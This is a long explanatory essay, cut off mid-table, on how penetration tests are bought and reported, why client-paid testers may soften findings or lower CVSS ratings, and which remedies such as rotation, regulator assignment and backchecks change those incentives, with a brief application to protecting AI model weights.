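# Penetration testers chosen and paid by the company they test

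## How penetration tests are bought, reported and used

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a company's systems that ends in a report of the weaknesses found. Most companies lack the skills to run one themselves, so they hire a specialist firm. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". A vulnerability scan is cheaper and shallower, because it uses software to look for known weaknesses but does not use them to get in. *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024), a guide from the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, likens a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and a penetration test to picking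 the lock.

In practice the distinction between the two is unclear. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, drew on interviews with 54 people, nearly all in the UK, of whom 32 worked for testing firms. Some of those firms exploited the weaknesses they found only if a client asked. One described clients who forbade the break-in but gave the testers a login so they could carry on as if it had worked.

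The company being tested usually picks the testing firm, pays the fee, comments on the draft report and decides whether to hire the firm again. Customers, insurers, auditors and regulators may then rely on the result. How much does this arrangement distort the reports, and would rotating the testers or having a regulator assign them help?

### One commission from start to finish

Some companies buy penetration tests to win business. A payroll software company, for example, might need to show evidence of an independent security test before a large employer will sign a contract. NCC Group's *The seven phases of a penetration test*, a large testing firm's guide for buyers, opens with a similar case, in which a board wants an external test because it will help with marketing. Other organisations buy tests to follow rules or guidance. The payment card industry's standard requires a test at least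 once a year, and MHCLG's *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, internal guidance from the UK's housing and local government ministry, asks teams to aim for one at least every 12 months.

The payroll company asks several firms to bid and struggles to compare them. One buyer told Knowles and colleagues that it almost felt as if you had to be "an expert yourself to buy an expert". The sellers complained that buyers chose mainly on price and allowed little discussion before the bid.

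To set the scope, the testing firm next sends a questionnaire or holds a call, then writes a proposal that the two sides negotiate until the client signs. The proposal specifies which systems the testers may attack, whether they work on the live system or a copy, whether they see the source code, and how many days they have. The fee is usually a fixed price for those days, so the testers stop when the time runs out, even if they haven't covered everything. *Misinterpreted*, an essay by Include Security, another testing firm, gives the example of a budget that buys one week on a very large application.

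The client's signature also makes the attack lawful. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in the UK under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Testing firms prefer to rely on a document in which the client states that it has authority over the systems to be tested. Most of the firms that Knowles and colleagues interviewed asked for no further proof unless a cloud provider hosted the system.

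On the first day the testers meet the client's engineers. They learn how the application works, draw up a plan and start attacking, and each weakness they find tends to lead them to new places to look. NCC Group usually alerts the client at once to anything it rates high or critical and keeps the rest for a weekly update or the closing call. Before that call the testers send a draft report with every finding, its impact and the steps to reproduce it. The engineers read it and ask questions, and the testers add details and comments from the call to the final version.

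Showing the client a draft can make the report more accurate, because the client's engineers may know of a second defence that blocks the attack or notice that the testers misread how a feature works. But it also lets the client press for gentler wording or a lower severity rating.

The payroll company then fixes what it can and may order a retest. Knowles, Baron and McGarr found that this usually costs extra, in *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, an earlier report on the same interviews. A retest covers only the weaknesses already on the list and any new flaws in the repairs. The testers mark each item as fixed, not fixed or, if the client has decided to accept it, "won't fix".

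The last document is a summary for the client's own customers. NCC Group's version gives the scope, the time spent, the method, an outline of the first results and the state of each issue after the retest. It omits the instructions for exploiting the flaws, which would help an attacker. A customer such as a large employer can't tell from the summary whether the testers rated a weakness correctly.

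A year later, the payroll company needs a new report. Many clients of Include Security have the same systems tested periodically, and the firm saves time by starting from its old reports. Repeat testing also makes each client a source of future fees, which the firm can lose.

### Private advice and public assurance

The payroll company can use its report privately, as a list of things for its engineers to fix, or give the report or its summary to an outside reader as assurance that the product is safe to buy. Include Security writes its reports for both purposes. It lists its audiences as the client, the client's customers, auditors, and its own staff on the next engagement.

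When a company buys a penetration test only for its own use, it matters little that the company chooses the tester. The company suffers if an attacker finds a weakness that the testers missed or played down, so a company that wants to know its weaknesses has good reason to hire the most rigorous firm it can afford. It may still choose badly because quality is hard to judge, but a regulator would choose better only if it knew more than the company.

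Within a company, the manager who commissions the test may also be the one whose work is being tested. A provider told Knowles and colleagues that clients want "a tick in the box and resent any issues found". Where that is true, the company's own board is in much the same position as an outside reader of the report.

The incentives reverse when a company buys a penetration test to assure outsiders. The outsiders want an accurate report, but the client, who hires the testers, wants a reassuring one. Include Security, whose essay begins with the plea "I need a clean report!", has often had alarmed responses from clients who feared that customers would leave if they saw any vulnerability.

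Even if a tester refuses that plea, outside readers may still get a false picture. Few findings may mean that the software is sound after years of testing and repair. They may also mean that the scope left out the risky parts, the test was too short, some features did not work in the test copy, the testers saw no source code, or the testers were not very good. The client controls nearly all of these, including the testers' skill, through its choice of firm, so its choices can distort what outside readers learn even when nobody alters the report.

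Testers, however, generally like breaking into systems and want to show that they can. Knowles and colleagues cite earlier work by Geer and Harthorne on the tension between clients, who want meaningful results that they can also advertise, and testers, who mainly want to find flaws. A powerful outside reader can also take back some control. According to NCC Group, a company that demands a test from its supplier will usually list what the scope must include. The large employer in the example could do the same, although the payroll company would still choose the tester and see the draft first.

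### Who approves the testers

Outside readers who cannot judge a report may look instead for a badge on its cover. The best-known badge comes from CREST, a not-for-profit industry body with its roots in the UK. CREST's *Complaints Process* (2026) defines a member firm as one that has met the requirements for at least one discipline, such as penetration testing, accepted the code of conduct and paid its fees. CREST audits the firm's quality processes, data handling and technical methods, and checks that it has competent staff. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) requires firms to be objective and independent, and to act in the client's best interests at all times. These duties can conflict when the client wants a flattering document to show its customers. The code does not rank them, but it requires firms to challenge unethical requests in writing. Firms may not disclose results to third parties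 without the client's approval unless the law, a regulator or the owner of a testing scheme requires it. CREST can suspend or expel a firm that breaks the code, but it states that it does not underwrite the results of its members' work. Its complaints process deals with disputes between a firm and its client, and a client who receives a lenient report has little reason to complain. When Knowles and colleagues conducted their interviews, CREST did not audit reports.

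The British government goes further for its own systems. Under its CHECK scheme, the NCSC approves firms to test government departments, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure, though the client still chooses and pays the firm. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires team leaders and members to hold professional titles and security clearance, and requires the firm and client to agree a realistic amount of time for the test. If the client insists on an unsuitable test, the firm must record its advice and the client's decision in the report. The report must also list any restrictions the client imposed and explain any reduction in a severity rating. Firms send the NCSC a copy of each report on systems classified below SECRET. According to NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* (2024), staff sample this work at random through the year, so someone the client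 did not choose may read any of these reports. The guide acknowledges that some clients dislike this, and the NCSC promises them that it will not name and shame anyone. Reviewers can catch a poor explanation or an unexplained downgrade, but finding a weakness that the testers never wrote down would take a backcheck, which is an independent repeat of part of the test.

The payment card industry runs a larger scheme on similar lines. Visa, Mastercard and other card brands set up the PCI Security Standards Council, whose data security standard binds every business that handles card payments. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) describes how merchants prove compliance to the bank that processes their payments. Most fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and buy a quarterly scan from an approved scanning vendor. The largest, with more than six million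 card transactions a year, also need an on-site audit by a qualified security assessor. The council tests each scanning vendor's product before listing the vendor and repeats the approval every year, but its *Approved Scanning Vendors* warns that a listing is not an endorsement. Since 2021 the council has also required assessor firms to have a conflict-of-interest policy, according to its *Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021). It marks vendors and assessors that break its rules as "In Remediation" on its public lists.

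Merchants choose their own scanning vendor, and the council's guide to scanning advises them to contact several and select a suitable one. A scan passes if it shows no vulnerability ranked medium or high, and a merchant that fails makes repairs and scans again until it passes. The bank that relies on the certificate has no part in the hiring, although the guide suggests that merchants ask it about any partnerships it has with vendors. The yearly penetration test is separate from the scan, and Knowles and colleagues found that the standard did not require the tester to hold any certification.

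### The market in 2026

Scanning is a packaged product with a yearly price. The six services that Rahaman and colleagues tried cost from $250 to $2,995. Penetration tests have no comparable list price because each firm quotes for the scope of the job, which is one reason buyers find bids hard to compare.

AI is changing how firms carry out penetration tests. Poireault (2026), in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, reports that CREST added an optional AI module to its penetration testing accreditation in July 2026. The module covers how responsibly a firm governs its use of AI, and ten firms had gained it by early September, including ImmuniWeb, Packetlabs and Thoropass. In a CREST report from March, 69% of providers used AI in their daily services and 76% had increased their use over the previous year.

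A second CREST study covered only 26 providers of threat-led penetration tests, which imitate known attackers against live systems, usually under a financial regulator's scheme. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of them used AI beyond experimentation, most commonly for reporting and assessment. They were much warier of autonomous testing, in which AI carries out attacks on its own. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question allowed it, and one commercial provider did. Asked what needs the client's explicit approval, 62% named autonomous testing and 92% named sending client information to an outside AI service.

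Cheaper labour may eventually ease the limit on testing days, so that a small budget covers a whole application. The client would still hire the tester and, going by the providers' view of approvals, would also have a say in which AI tools the testers may use.

### Why the question arises for AI developers

Letting the client choose the tester matters most when outside readers have no other way to check the client's security. This is the case for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of their value is in model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who steals a copy of the weights gets the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it, and can run it on other machines, away from the developer's monitoring and rules of use. The thief may then harm people who have no contract with the developer.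 Governments, customers and the public therefore have good reason to ask how well a developer guards its weights, and the developer has good reason to reassure them.

Anyone with an account can test how a model answers questions, but an outsider who attacked the servers that hold its weights, or tricked the staff who can reach them, would be breaking the law, since only the developer's permission makes such an attack a penetration test. Online shops are easier to study. Rahaman and colleagues examined 1,203 of their websites from the outside with a lightweight scanner of their own, but left out on-site audits, partly because they could not run experiments on them without the cooperation of the firms that provide the audits. The protections around model weights are mostly ones that only an on-site assessor can see: internal networks, staff access, and the rooms where the machines stand. For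 evidence about them, an outsider depends on the developer's own account or on testers the developer has let in.

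## What economic theory predicts when the client picks the assessor

A testing firm that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please its client. It also has a reason to be accurate, because it could lose other business if outsiders learn that it softened a report. Softening a report means making it more favourable than the evidence supports, whether by omission, wording, grouping or rating. Economists have studied the same conflict among financial auditors and credit rating agencies, which are also usually paid by the companies they assess.

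### What a tester loses with a client

Suppose the testers of the payroll company find a serious weakness, and the client presses them to rate it as medium. Softening the report pays the testing firm if

d × (difference in rehiring chance) × V > q × L

V is the value of the future work this client could bring. The difference in rehiring chance is how much more likely the client is to rehire the firm after a soft report than after an accurate one. The discount factor d accounts for money next year being worth less than money now. On the other side, q is the chance that the softening is discovered, and L is what the firm loses if it is.

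As an illustration, let V be £60,000 and d be 0.9, and let the client's chance of rehiring the firm be 0.9 after a soft report and 0.6 after an accurate one. The expected gain from softening is then 0.9 × 0.3 × £60,000, or £16,200. If exposure would cost the firm £500,000, its expected loss is £10,000 when q is 2% and £25,000 when q is 5%. Softening is therefore profitable at 2% but not at 5%, and the expected gain and loss are equal at 3.24%. So a firm may soften a report even when exposure would cost it more than eight times what the client is worth.

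DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained how an auditor can come to depend on a client even in a competitive market. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out the steps. An auditor's costs fall after the first year because it then knows the client. Rival bidders foresee these savings, so they bid less than the first year will cost them and plan to recover the loss through later fees. An auditor whom the client dismisses early never collects this later surplus, which economists call a quasi-rent.

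Suppose a testing firm's first penetration test for a client costs it £20,000 in staff time and its second costs £14,000. If the client buys only two tests, a rival would have to charge at least £20,000 for the second, so the incumbent can charge just under that and make almost £6,000. Competition for the first contract therefore pushes the opening price down to about £14,000. A firm that loses the client after the first test loses about £6,000.

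Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown a significant learning curve in auditing. Penetration testers probably have one, since Include Security saves time by starting from its old reports. But the inequality doesn't depend on a learning curve, because any profit on repeat work gives the client some hold over the tester.

DeAngelo also saw quasi-rents as a safeguard. An auditor that cheats to keep one client risks losing the quasi-rents from its other clients, which therefore act as a "collateral bond". A larger firm has a larger bond, so DeAngelo expected it to be more independent. In the inequality, having more clients raises L but doesn't change V, the value of any one client. The bond may still do little to deter an account manager whose bonus depends on a single large client.

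Independence is only part of quality. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defined quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Simunic and Stein found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovery very vague. The argument for penetration tests has the same weakness. A large firm has good reason to report what it finds but less reason to search hard, because readers seldom learn what a more thorough tester would have found.

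### Shopping for a favourable report

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that rates investments for the companies selling them. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only a bad one can default. The agency posts its fee, examines the investment and shows the seller a proposed rating. The seller pays only if it chooses to publish the rating, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. If the agency knowingly rates a bad investment as good and the investment defaults, investors ignore the agency from then on.

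The agency inflates the rating whenever its fee exceeds q × L, where L is the future profit it would lose. The value of q is the chance that the agency's private warning was right multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If those chances are 80% and 25%, q is 20%, and the agency inflates the rating for any fee above a fifth of L.

The agency can charge a seller more for a good rating when more investors take ratings at face value instead of recognising its incentive to inflate them. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in booms, when trust is high and defaults are rare. They also expect agencies to favour sellers that come back often or bring large issues. In a two-period version of the model, the agency is honest in the first period only if future profits count for more than 1/q times as much as present ones, or more than five times as much when q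 is 20%.

A penetration tester usually gets the same fee whatever it finds, so it has less to gain immediately from a favourable report. The prospect of being rehired restores some of that incentive, but the reward comes later. Customers who accept any test report as proof that a product is safe are similar to the trusting investors.

Clients can mislead outside readers even if every tester is honest. Suppose two firms each have a 70% chance of finding a serious weakness. A client that commissions one test gets a clean report 30% of the time. If it commissions a test from each firm and the results are independent, at least one firm misses the weakness 51% of the time, and the client can show its customers only that firm's report. A client can avoid the second fee by tester shopping, which means choosing a firm because it expects leniency.

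More competition may make this worse. In Bolton and colleagues' model, two truthful rating agencies produce a worse outcome than one truthful agency, because the seller has more chances to pick a flattering rating to show trusting investors. Two truthful agencies still produce a better outcome than a single agency that inflates its ratings. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, found that competition also makes agencies more prone to inflate.

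Bolton and colleagues propose making sellers pay before they see a rating and making agencies disclose every rating they produce. Upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, and disclosure stops the seller from hiding a bad one. For penetration tests, the disclosure rule would stop a client from commissioning two reports and showing only one.

### Bias in testers who think they are honest

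The discussion so far assumes that a tester who softens a report does so knowingly, after weighing the gain against the risk. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes auditors who are biased without being corrupt. Because the organisations they audit hire them, pay them and can fire them, auditors find it hard to judge impartially even when they mean to.

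Penetration testing leaves much room for such bias because testers have to estimate how hard a weakness is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do with it. If the client's engineers say that another defence would block the attack, a tester who likes them and expects to work with them again may accept the explanation too readily and give the weakness a lower rating, believing it to be correct.

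In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgements. Ties to an interested party swayed both, even when people had clear incentives to be objective in private. The participants seem to have believed their own biased assessments.

This weakens the case for relying on penalties. A tester who sincerely thinks a rating is correct sees little risk of exposure, so a larger L has little effect. Disclosing the conflict may not help either. According to Martin's summary of a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, readers cannot accurately allow for an auditor's disclosed conflict, and disclosure could even increase the auditor's bias. Stricter standards would leave much of the problem in place, because even slight ambiguity can produce a biased judgement.

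Changing who hires the tester could reduce both kinds of softening. A tester assigned by a regulator or another independent body has less to gain from pleasing the client and less reason to identify with it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) treats an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, partly as a test of whether auditors' ties to their clients would survive new incentives, and the auditors' reports became more truthful.

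### The incentive to overstate

Testers can also gain by making a system look worse than it is. A client that pays for two weeks of work and receives an almost empty report may doubt that the test was worth the price. To avoid this, a tester can fill the report with trivial findings or rate an ordinary weakness as severe.

A testing firm has more reason to overstate its findings if it also sells repairs. Packetlabs' *Should Your Penetration Testing Vendor Fix Your Findings?* warns that such a firm benefits from more findings and more serious ones, and that a referral arrangement with a partner can have the same effect. Packetlabs is a testing firm that sells no repairs, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the incentive is real.

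Selling repair work can offset some of a testing firm's incentive to soften its findings. In the worked example, softening gained the firm £16,200 at an expected cost of £10,000. If playing down the weakness also lost the firm £8,000 of profit on repairs, the expected cost would rise to £18,000 and softening would no longer pay. But the profit on repairs might also lead the firm to exaggerate other findings. An outside reader cannot count on the two distortions to cancel out, since the firm can play down one embarrassing weakness and pad the rest of the report with minor ones.

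Whether a tester has more incentive to exaggerate or soften findings depends largely on why the client bought the test. A security manager who wants a bigger budget may welcome alarming findings, while a sales director who needs to reassure a customer will not. The client can also catch exaggeration more easily than outside readers can catch softening. Its engineers see the draft, can try to reproduce each attack and have good reason to dispute ratings that are too high, but nobody on the client's side has the same reason to dispute ratings that are too low. Softening is therefore the greater danger when the client buys the report to reassure outsiders.

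### When reputation is enough

The £500,000 loss in the worked example may be far too small. A firm with 300 clients worth £60,000 each has £18 million of business to lose. If exposure would drive all of them away, even a 0.1% chance of it means an expected loss of £18,000, which is more than the £16,200 gain from pleasing one client. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, similarly treats how an auditor's fee income is spread across clients as key to its private incentives for quality. A firm can also lose everything. Bolton and colleagues cite the downfall of Arthur Andersen, auditor of the energy company Enron, as a severe punishment for a firm whose business was to certify others.

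Clients may also want a strict assessor. Simunic and Stein note that companies often leave a satisfactory local accountant for a well-known national firm when they first sell securities to the public. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether the managers are honest, and a credible auditor reassures them. If large employers accepted reports only from testers known for rigour, the payroll company would pay extra for such a firm. A lenient tester would then lose work, and the difference in rehiring chance in the inequality would become negative.

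This argument is strong where outside readers can tell strict testers from lenient ones, which requires missed and softened findings to come to light. But several things must happen before a softened finding hurts the tester. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker uses the weakness, a 50% chance that investigators then trace the breach to it, and a 20% chance that an outsider then gets to compare the breach with the old report. Multiplying these gives a q of 2%, at which softening pays in the worked example. The last condition is hard to meet in practice because CREST's code generally forbids its members to disclose results without the client's approval.

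Readers must also be able to tell a softened report from bad luck. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell for certain, after a default, whether the agency lied, and they call the assumption "somewhat extreme". It would be even more extreme in penetration testing, because after a breach a testing firm can truthfully say that it had five days, that the scope left out the affected server or that the client changed the software afterwards. Buyers also struggle to tell which testing firms are good. The firm must also expect to stay in business long enough to care about its reputation.

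The market for smart contract audits comes unusually close to meeting these conditions. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a public ledger. Their developers often hire an auditor for a fixed fee before launch, most reports are public, and a large theft is hard to hide. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) linked nearly 10,000 audit reports to thousands of services launched between January 2020 and January 2025, and to more than 300 breaches.

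When thieves broke into a service that an auditor had checked, the auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months, roughly a fifth of the average share of a leading firm. Landsman and colleagues found no statistically significant loss after six or twelve months. How the auditor handled the crisis also mattered. After the theft of $600 million from the service PolyNetwork, the auditor CertiK quickly published a detailed account of the attack and recovered fast, while its rival Hacken kept a low profile and lost more market share.

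A breach doesn't prove that the auditor softened its report, so a mild penalty may be fair. The study also offers some evidence that reputation matters. Services that had used lesser auditors often moved to leading ones after a breach, and audits by leading firms were associated with fewer breaches, though simply having an audit was not reliably so. But if the penalty fades within six months when breaches and reports are public, it is unlikely to be large in penetration testing, where both are usually private.

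### What each remedy changes

The table uses the worked example to show which part of the incentive each remedy affects. It keeps the earlier figures, with q at 2% unless stated otherwise, and assumes that the £60,000 comes from three future tests worth £20,000 each.

| Arrangement | Expected gain from softening | Expected loss | Does softening pay? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Client picks and rehires the tester | £16,200 | £10,000 | Yes |
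| Rotation, with one more test allowed | £5,400 | £10,000 | No |
| The same, plus £6,000 of work from other clients who want a lenient firm | £11,400 | £10,000 | Yes |
| Regulator assigns the tester | £0 | £10,000 | No |
| Client picks the tester, but backchecks raise q to 7% | £16,200 | £35,000 | No |

Rotation is a rule or habit of changing the testing firm, or its lead staff, after a set number of engagements. If the firm itself must change, V shrinks as the limit approaches and reaches zero at the last permitted test. But the client still picks the next firm, and a tester with a reputation for leniency can replace the lost work with work from other companies. In Gujarat, false reports persisted even though no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The client also loses the old testers' knowledge of its system, which makes each new firm's first test more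 expensive or less thorough.

When an outside body assigns the tester, a critical report no longer hurts the tester's chance of being rehired, because the client's opinion of the report doesn't decide who does the next test. This works only if the client can't reward the tester in other ways, such as with consulting contracts, and the assigning body doesn't drop testers whom clients find difficult. Somebody also has to fix the fee. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor free to set its own fee after assignment could charge a plant as much as the plant would pay to avoid a bad report.

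Central payment, in which testers draw their fees from a common fund, does less to reduce the client's influence if the client still chooses the firm, because the client can take next year's work away. When testers are also assigned to clients, central payment prevents the client from using late payment or haggling over the fee as pressure.

Neither measure makes a tester work hard. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency that is paid upfront, and whose care nobody can observe, will do as little as it can, so they also want a regulator to oversee rating methods. An assigned penetration tester with a guaranteed fee could likewise run a few automated tools and write an honest report of the little it found.

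Backchecks can deal with both carelessness and softening if they lead to a penalty. Suppose an independent team repeats part of one test in ten and catches half of the softened reports it examines. That raises q by five percentage points, from 2% to 7%. The £35,000 expected loss in the table assumes that failing a backcheck costs the firm £500,000, the same as public exposure. If the only consequence were a private warning, the extra five points would add very little to the expected loss.

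Repeating a penetration test is harder than repeating a pollution reading. Two honest teams with a week each may find different weaknesses, so one missed finding is weak evidence against the first team. Reviewers would need to look for a pattern of missed findings across many of a testing firm's reports. They can judge a low severity rating more directly, because the tester's notes usually contain the evidence for it.

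## How reports are softened and severity ratings lowered

A client can make the results of a penetration test look better at almost every stage. Before the test, it can leave risky systems out of the scope or pay for too few days of testing. After reading the draft, it can ask the testers to drop a finding, merge several findings into one, choose gentler words or lower a severity rating. Later, it can give customers a summary letter that sounds better than the full report. Outside readers seldom see this, so most of the evidence comes from testers and clients who have described their work.

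Knowles and colleagues carried out the largest set of interviews, in a joint project of Lancaster University and the British Standards Institution (BSI). Besides the 32 people from testing firms, they interviewed 15 clients and 7 people from government departments, a standards body and industry bodies. Their first report came out in May 2015, so it describes the market of more than a decade ago. They were studying whether penetration testing needed new standards, and the softening of reports came up only in passing.

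### Narrow scopes and short tests

Several clients told Knowles and colleagues that organisations like theirs were deliberately narrowing the scope of tests so that testers would find less. These clients had to buy CHECK tests to comply with the rules of the Public Services Network, which UK public bodies shared, and they blamed the scheme's penalties for the practice. Two people from CHECK testing firms had also heard of it. One client wanted a wide scope because a single large test would cost less than a compulsory test of some systems and a voluntary test of the rest, but every extra weakness found would have made that organisation look worse than its peers.

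This is hearsay, since the clients were describing other organisations. Still, clients and testers gave the same account, and neither group had an obvious reason to invent it.

Michel (2017), in *The Validity of Penetration Tests*, gives a tester's account of the same problem. Michel worked for the testing firm Coalfire Labs but wrote the article in a personal capacity for the journal of ISACA, an association for IT auditors. In the most drastic case, the testers received two IP addresses, and the results had to represent the security of an entire cloud infrastructure. Other scopes left out the systems that control who can log in, or ruled out basic methods of attack. The companies still got their accreditation. Some were confused when testers with a wider scope later broke into systems that had already passed.

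Michel allows that a narrow scope can be an honest mistake. Some companies don't know what systems they own or how those systems work, and some discover only after the test that the scope was wrong. The tester may also have had no say in the scope. In the payment card industry, the company and its qualified security assessor agree on the scope before the company contracts for a penetration test.

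A client can also restrict what testers do to the systems and people in scope. Some testing firms offer staged attacks on employees, such as fake emails that ask for a password. The firm researches the company from public sources and proposes targets, who might include a senior executive. Knowles and colleagues heard of several cases in which the client sent back a list of other people to target, who could be more junior. The client may have good reasons to spare an executive, but a real attacker would not be bound by the client's list. One tester also said that most clients disliked having weaknesses exploited, so the firm usually avoided doing so. A client can more easily dismiss a report that says an attacker "could" reach the payroll records than one that includes a copy of them.

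Too little time has much the same effect as too little scope. Michel saw testers run out of time before they could take over a whole network. One tester told Knowles and colleagues that even experienced staff could not meet a published standard for checking web applications in the time clients would pay for. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of security testers, describes the shortcuts they take to save time. They may begin a test of an internal network as if an attacker had already got in, ask for an administrator's account, or have the antivirus software switched off. The testers argued that a patient attacker would eventually get past these obstacles.

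Such shortcuts can make a short test more revealing, because the testers spend their time on the parts that matter. But the client can also argue for a lower severity rating on the grounds that the testers got in only with its help. To judge whether that objection is fair, an outside reader needs to know about the shortcut and why it was used.

### Changes to the draft

First-hand accounts of a client trying to rewrite a report are rare. *A conflict of interest?*, an undated essay by Arango, a manager at the testing firm Fluid Attacks, gives one. The client's manager, who had hired the firm, demanded preliminary results, then commented on how to frame some findings, which to keep and which to remove. The firm "decided not to adjust everything", because the changes would have misrepresented what it found. After the presentation the client's manager shouted at the testers, and the client never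 hired them again.

As the economic theory predicts, the client in this story took future work away from a tester that would not soften its report. But the essay advertises the firm's independence and names neither the client nor the year. The phrase "not everything" also leaves open whether the firm made some of the changes. So the essay is evidence that a client asked for findings to be removed, but not that any were. Arango suggests that the motive may lie in how security managers are judged. Many report to the head of IT, and they have a strong incentive to play down findings if their bosses judge them by the number.

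Knowles and colleagues report no case of a client getting a draft changed, though they interviewed many people. In Faily, McAlaney and Iacob's *Ethical Dilemmas and Dimensions in Penetration Testing*, eight British testers said they rarely faced moral dilemmas. The dilemmas the researchers did identify were about how to weigh a company's interests against those of its staff, and how rigidly to plan a test. None of the testers in IT Brew's *Why penetration testers need presentation skills* (2023) reported a heated argument with a client.

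This counts against the idea that testers constantly have to resist demands for a clean report, but it is weaker evidence that reports are accurate. All eight of the British testers held recognised qualifications and worked for CREST member firms or government teams. One of them said that a tester making a decision is on the right lines if the client is happy. Someone who thinks this way may agree to a lower rating without noticing a dilemma, which is the kind of bias Bazerman and colleagues described in auditors. In a second paper on the same interviews, *Ethical Hazards and Safeguards in Penetration Testing*, Faily, Iacob and Field do list clients who "downplay the significance of problems found" among the situations that make unethical behaviour more likely. They do not say whether those clients wanted the report changed or just ignored it.

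Merging findings is harder to document, and neither Arango nor Michel gives an example. Suppose the payroll company's testers can read other companies' payslips through six pages of its website. They could report six high-severity findings, or one finding called "access controls need improvement". A customer who counts findings will get a very different impression from each version.

Reporting the same kind of flaw on six pages as a single finding may be better than listing six, because all six flaws may come from one mistake that needs one repair. Large clients told Knowles and colleagues that they wanted more analysis of root causes, which only seven of the 32 people from testing firms said they provided. Merging the flaws softens the report if it no longer lists all six pages, or if it gives the whole group the rating of the least severe flaw. Listing weaknesses separately can also mislead.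 Three medium weaknesses may together let an attacker take over a system, but each looks tolerable if the report doesn't describe the combined attack.

Testers openly adjust their wording. Segrue (2020), who writes for the testing firm TrustedSec, advises colleagues in *An Update On Non-Aggressive Reporting* to fit the tone of the executive summary to the client. If a client wants a report to force change inside the company, the tester can be harsher. For others, a more empathetic style may work better, as long as the client fully understands the risks. Segrue wants the findings themselves kept to short factual statements.

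That advice is sensible for a private report, which is meant to get the client to act. It causes trouble when outsiders read the summary, because two companies with the same weaknesses may receive summaries that sound quite different. A customer who reads only the summaries would think the company with the gentler one was safer.

The summary letter offers the most room for creating a favourable impression, but there is the least evidence of this happening, as none of these testers describes a letter that misrepresented the full report. A letter could do so without containing a false sentence. "The testers found no critical vulnerabilities" would be true of a report with nine high-severity findings, and "the company has addressed all findings" could mean that it decided not to fix half of them.

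Some customers can test a supplier's system themselves. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of how smaller Danish companies demonstrate their security to business customers, describes a supplier that said it would share its newest report but would not order a new test on request. It said customers could attack the system themselves at any time if they gave notice. Few customers of a payroll company would have the money or skill to do this.

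### Customers who needed to pass

A client that cannot get a rating lowered can look for a more lenient firm. *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007), an article in the trade publication eWEEK, quotes Jeremiah Grossman, chief technology officer of WhiteHat Security, which was then one of 135 approved scanning vendors in the card industry. Some customers had disputed the severity of weaknesses because they needed to pass. "We sent them to another vendor we thought would pass them more easily," Grossman said, adding that he did not want a customer to be hacked through a weakness he had failed to find.

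Grossman thought merchants were mostly looking for the cheapest and weakest vendor, and that vendors faced no penalty for finding too little. Rich Mogull, a security consultant, told Vaas that companies say outright they will switch vendors if one is too tough.

Grossman's story is unusually good evidence of tester shopping because he was describing his own firm's conduct, and the story did not reflect especially well on the firm. However, it also made WhiteHat look strict and its rivals lenient, which was good for WhiteHat's business. Grossman did not say how many customers were involved, and the article does not say whether the other vendor passed them. The story also concerns automated scans, where a fixed pass mark gives the merchant a precise target. Rahaman and colleagues later tested card-industry scanners directly.

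Bob Russo, general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council, replied that vendors had to pass an arduous test of their scanning tools. He said he knew of no breach in recent years at a merchant complying with the standard, and that nobody had reported an incident that would justify changing the system. But he said the council did not investigate breaches, so it was poorly placed to learn whether a vendor had been lenient.

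A client's engineers may want a harsh rating even when its managers want a pass. Grossman said that IT staff at client companies often asked him for something they could use to make their managers fix security holes.

### How one judgement changes a score

Those customers were arguing about severity, which testers often express with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. It turns a rater's judgements about a weakness into a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains the system and released version 4.0 in 2023. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* that the base score in the earlier version 3.1 depends on eight choices. Four describe how an attacker would exploit the weakness, three describe the damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the system's data and services, and one records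 whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical.

Suppose the payroll company's website sometimes responds to an odd request with a fragment of another customer's data. Anyone on the internet can send the request without logging in, and no user has to be tricked into clicking anything. The testers judge the attack easy. The client's engineers reply that the attack complexity should be rated high, because the leak happens only for a moment after the server restarts and an attacker can't control when that happens.

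| Judgement | Draft report | After the client's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
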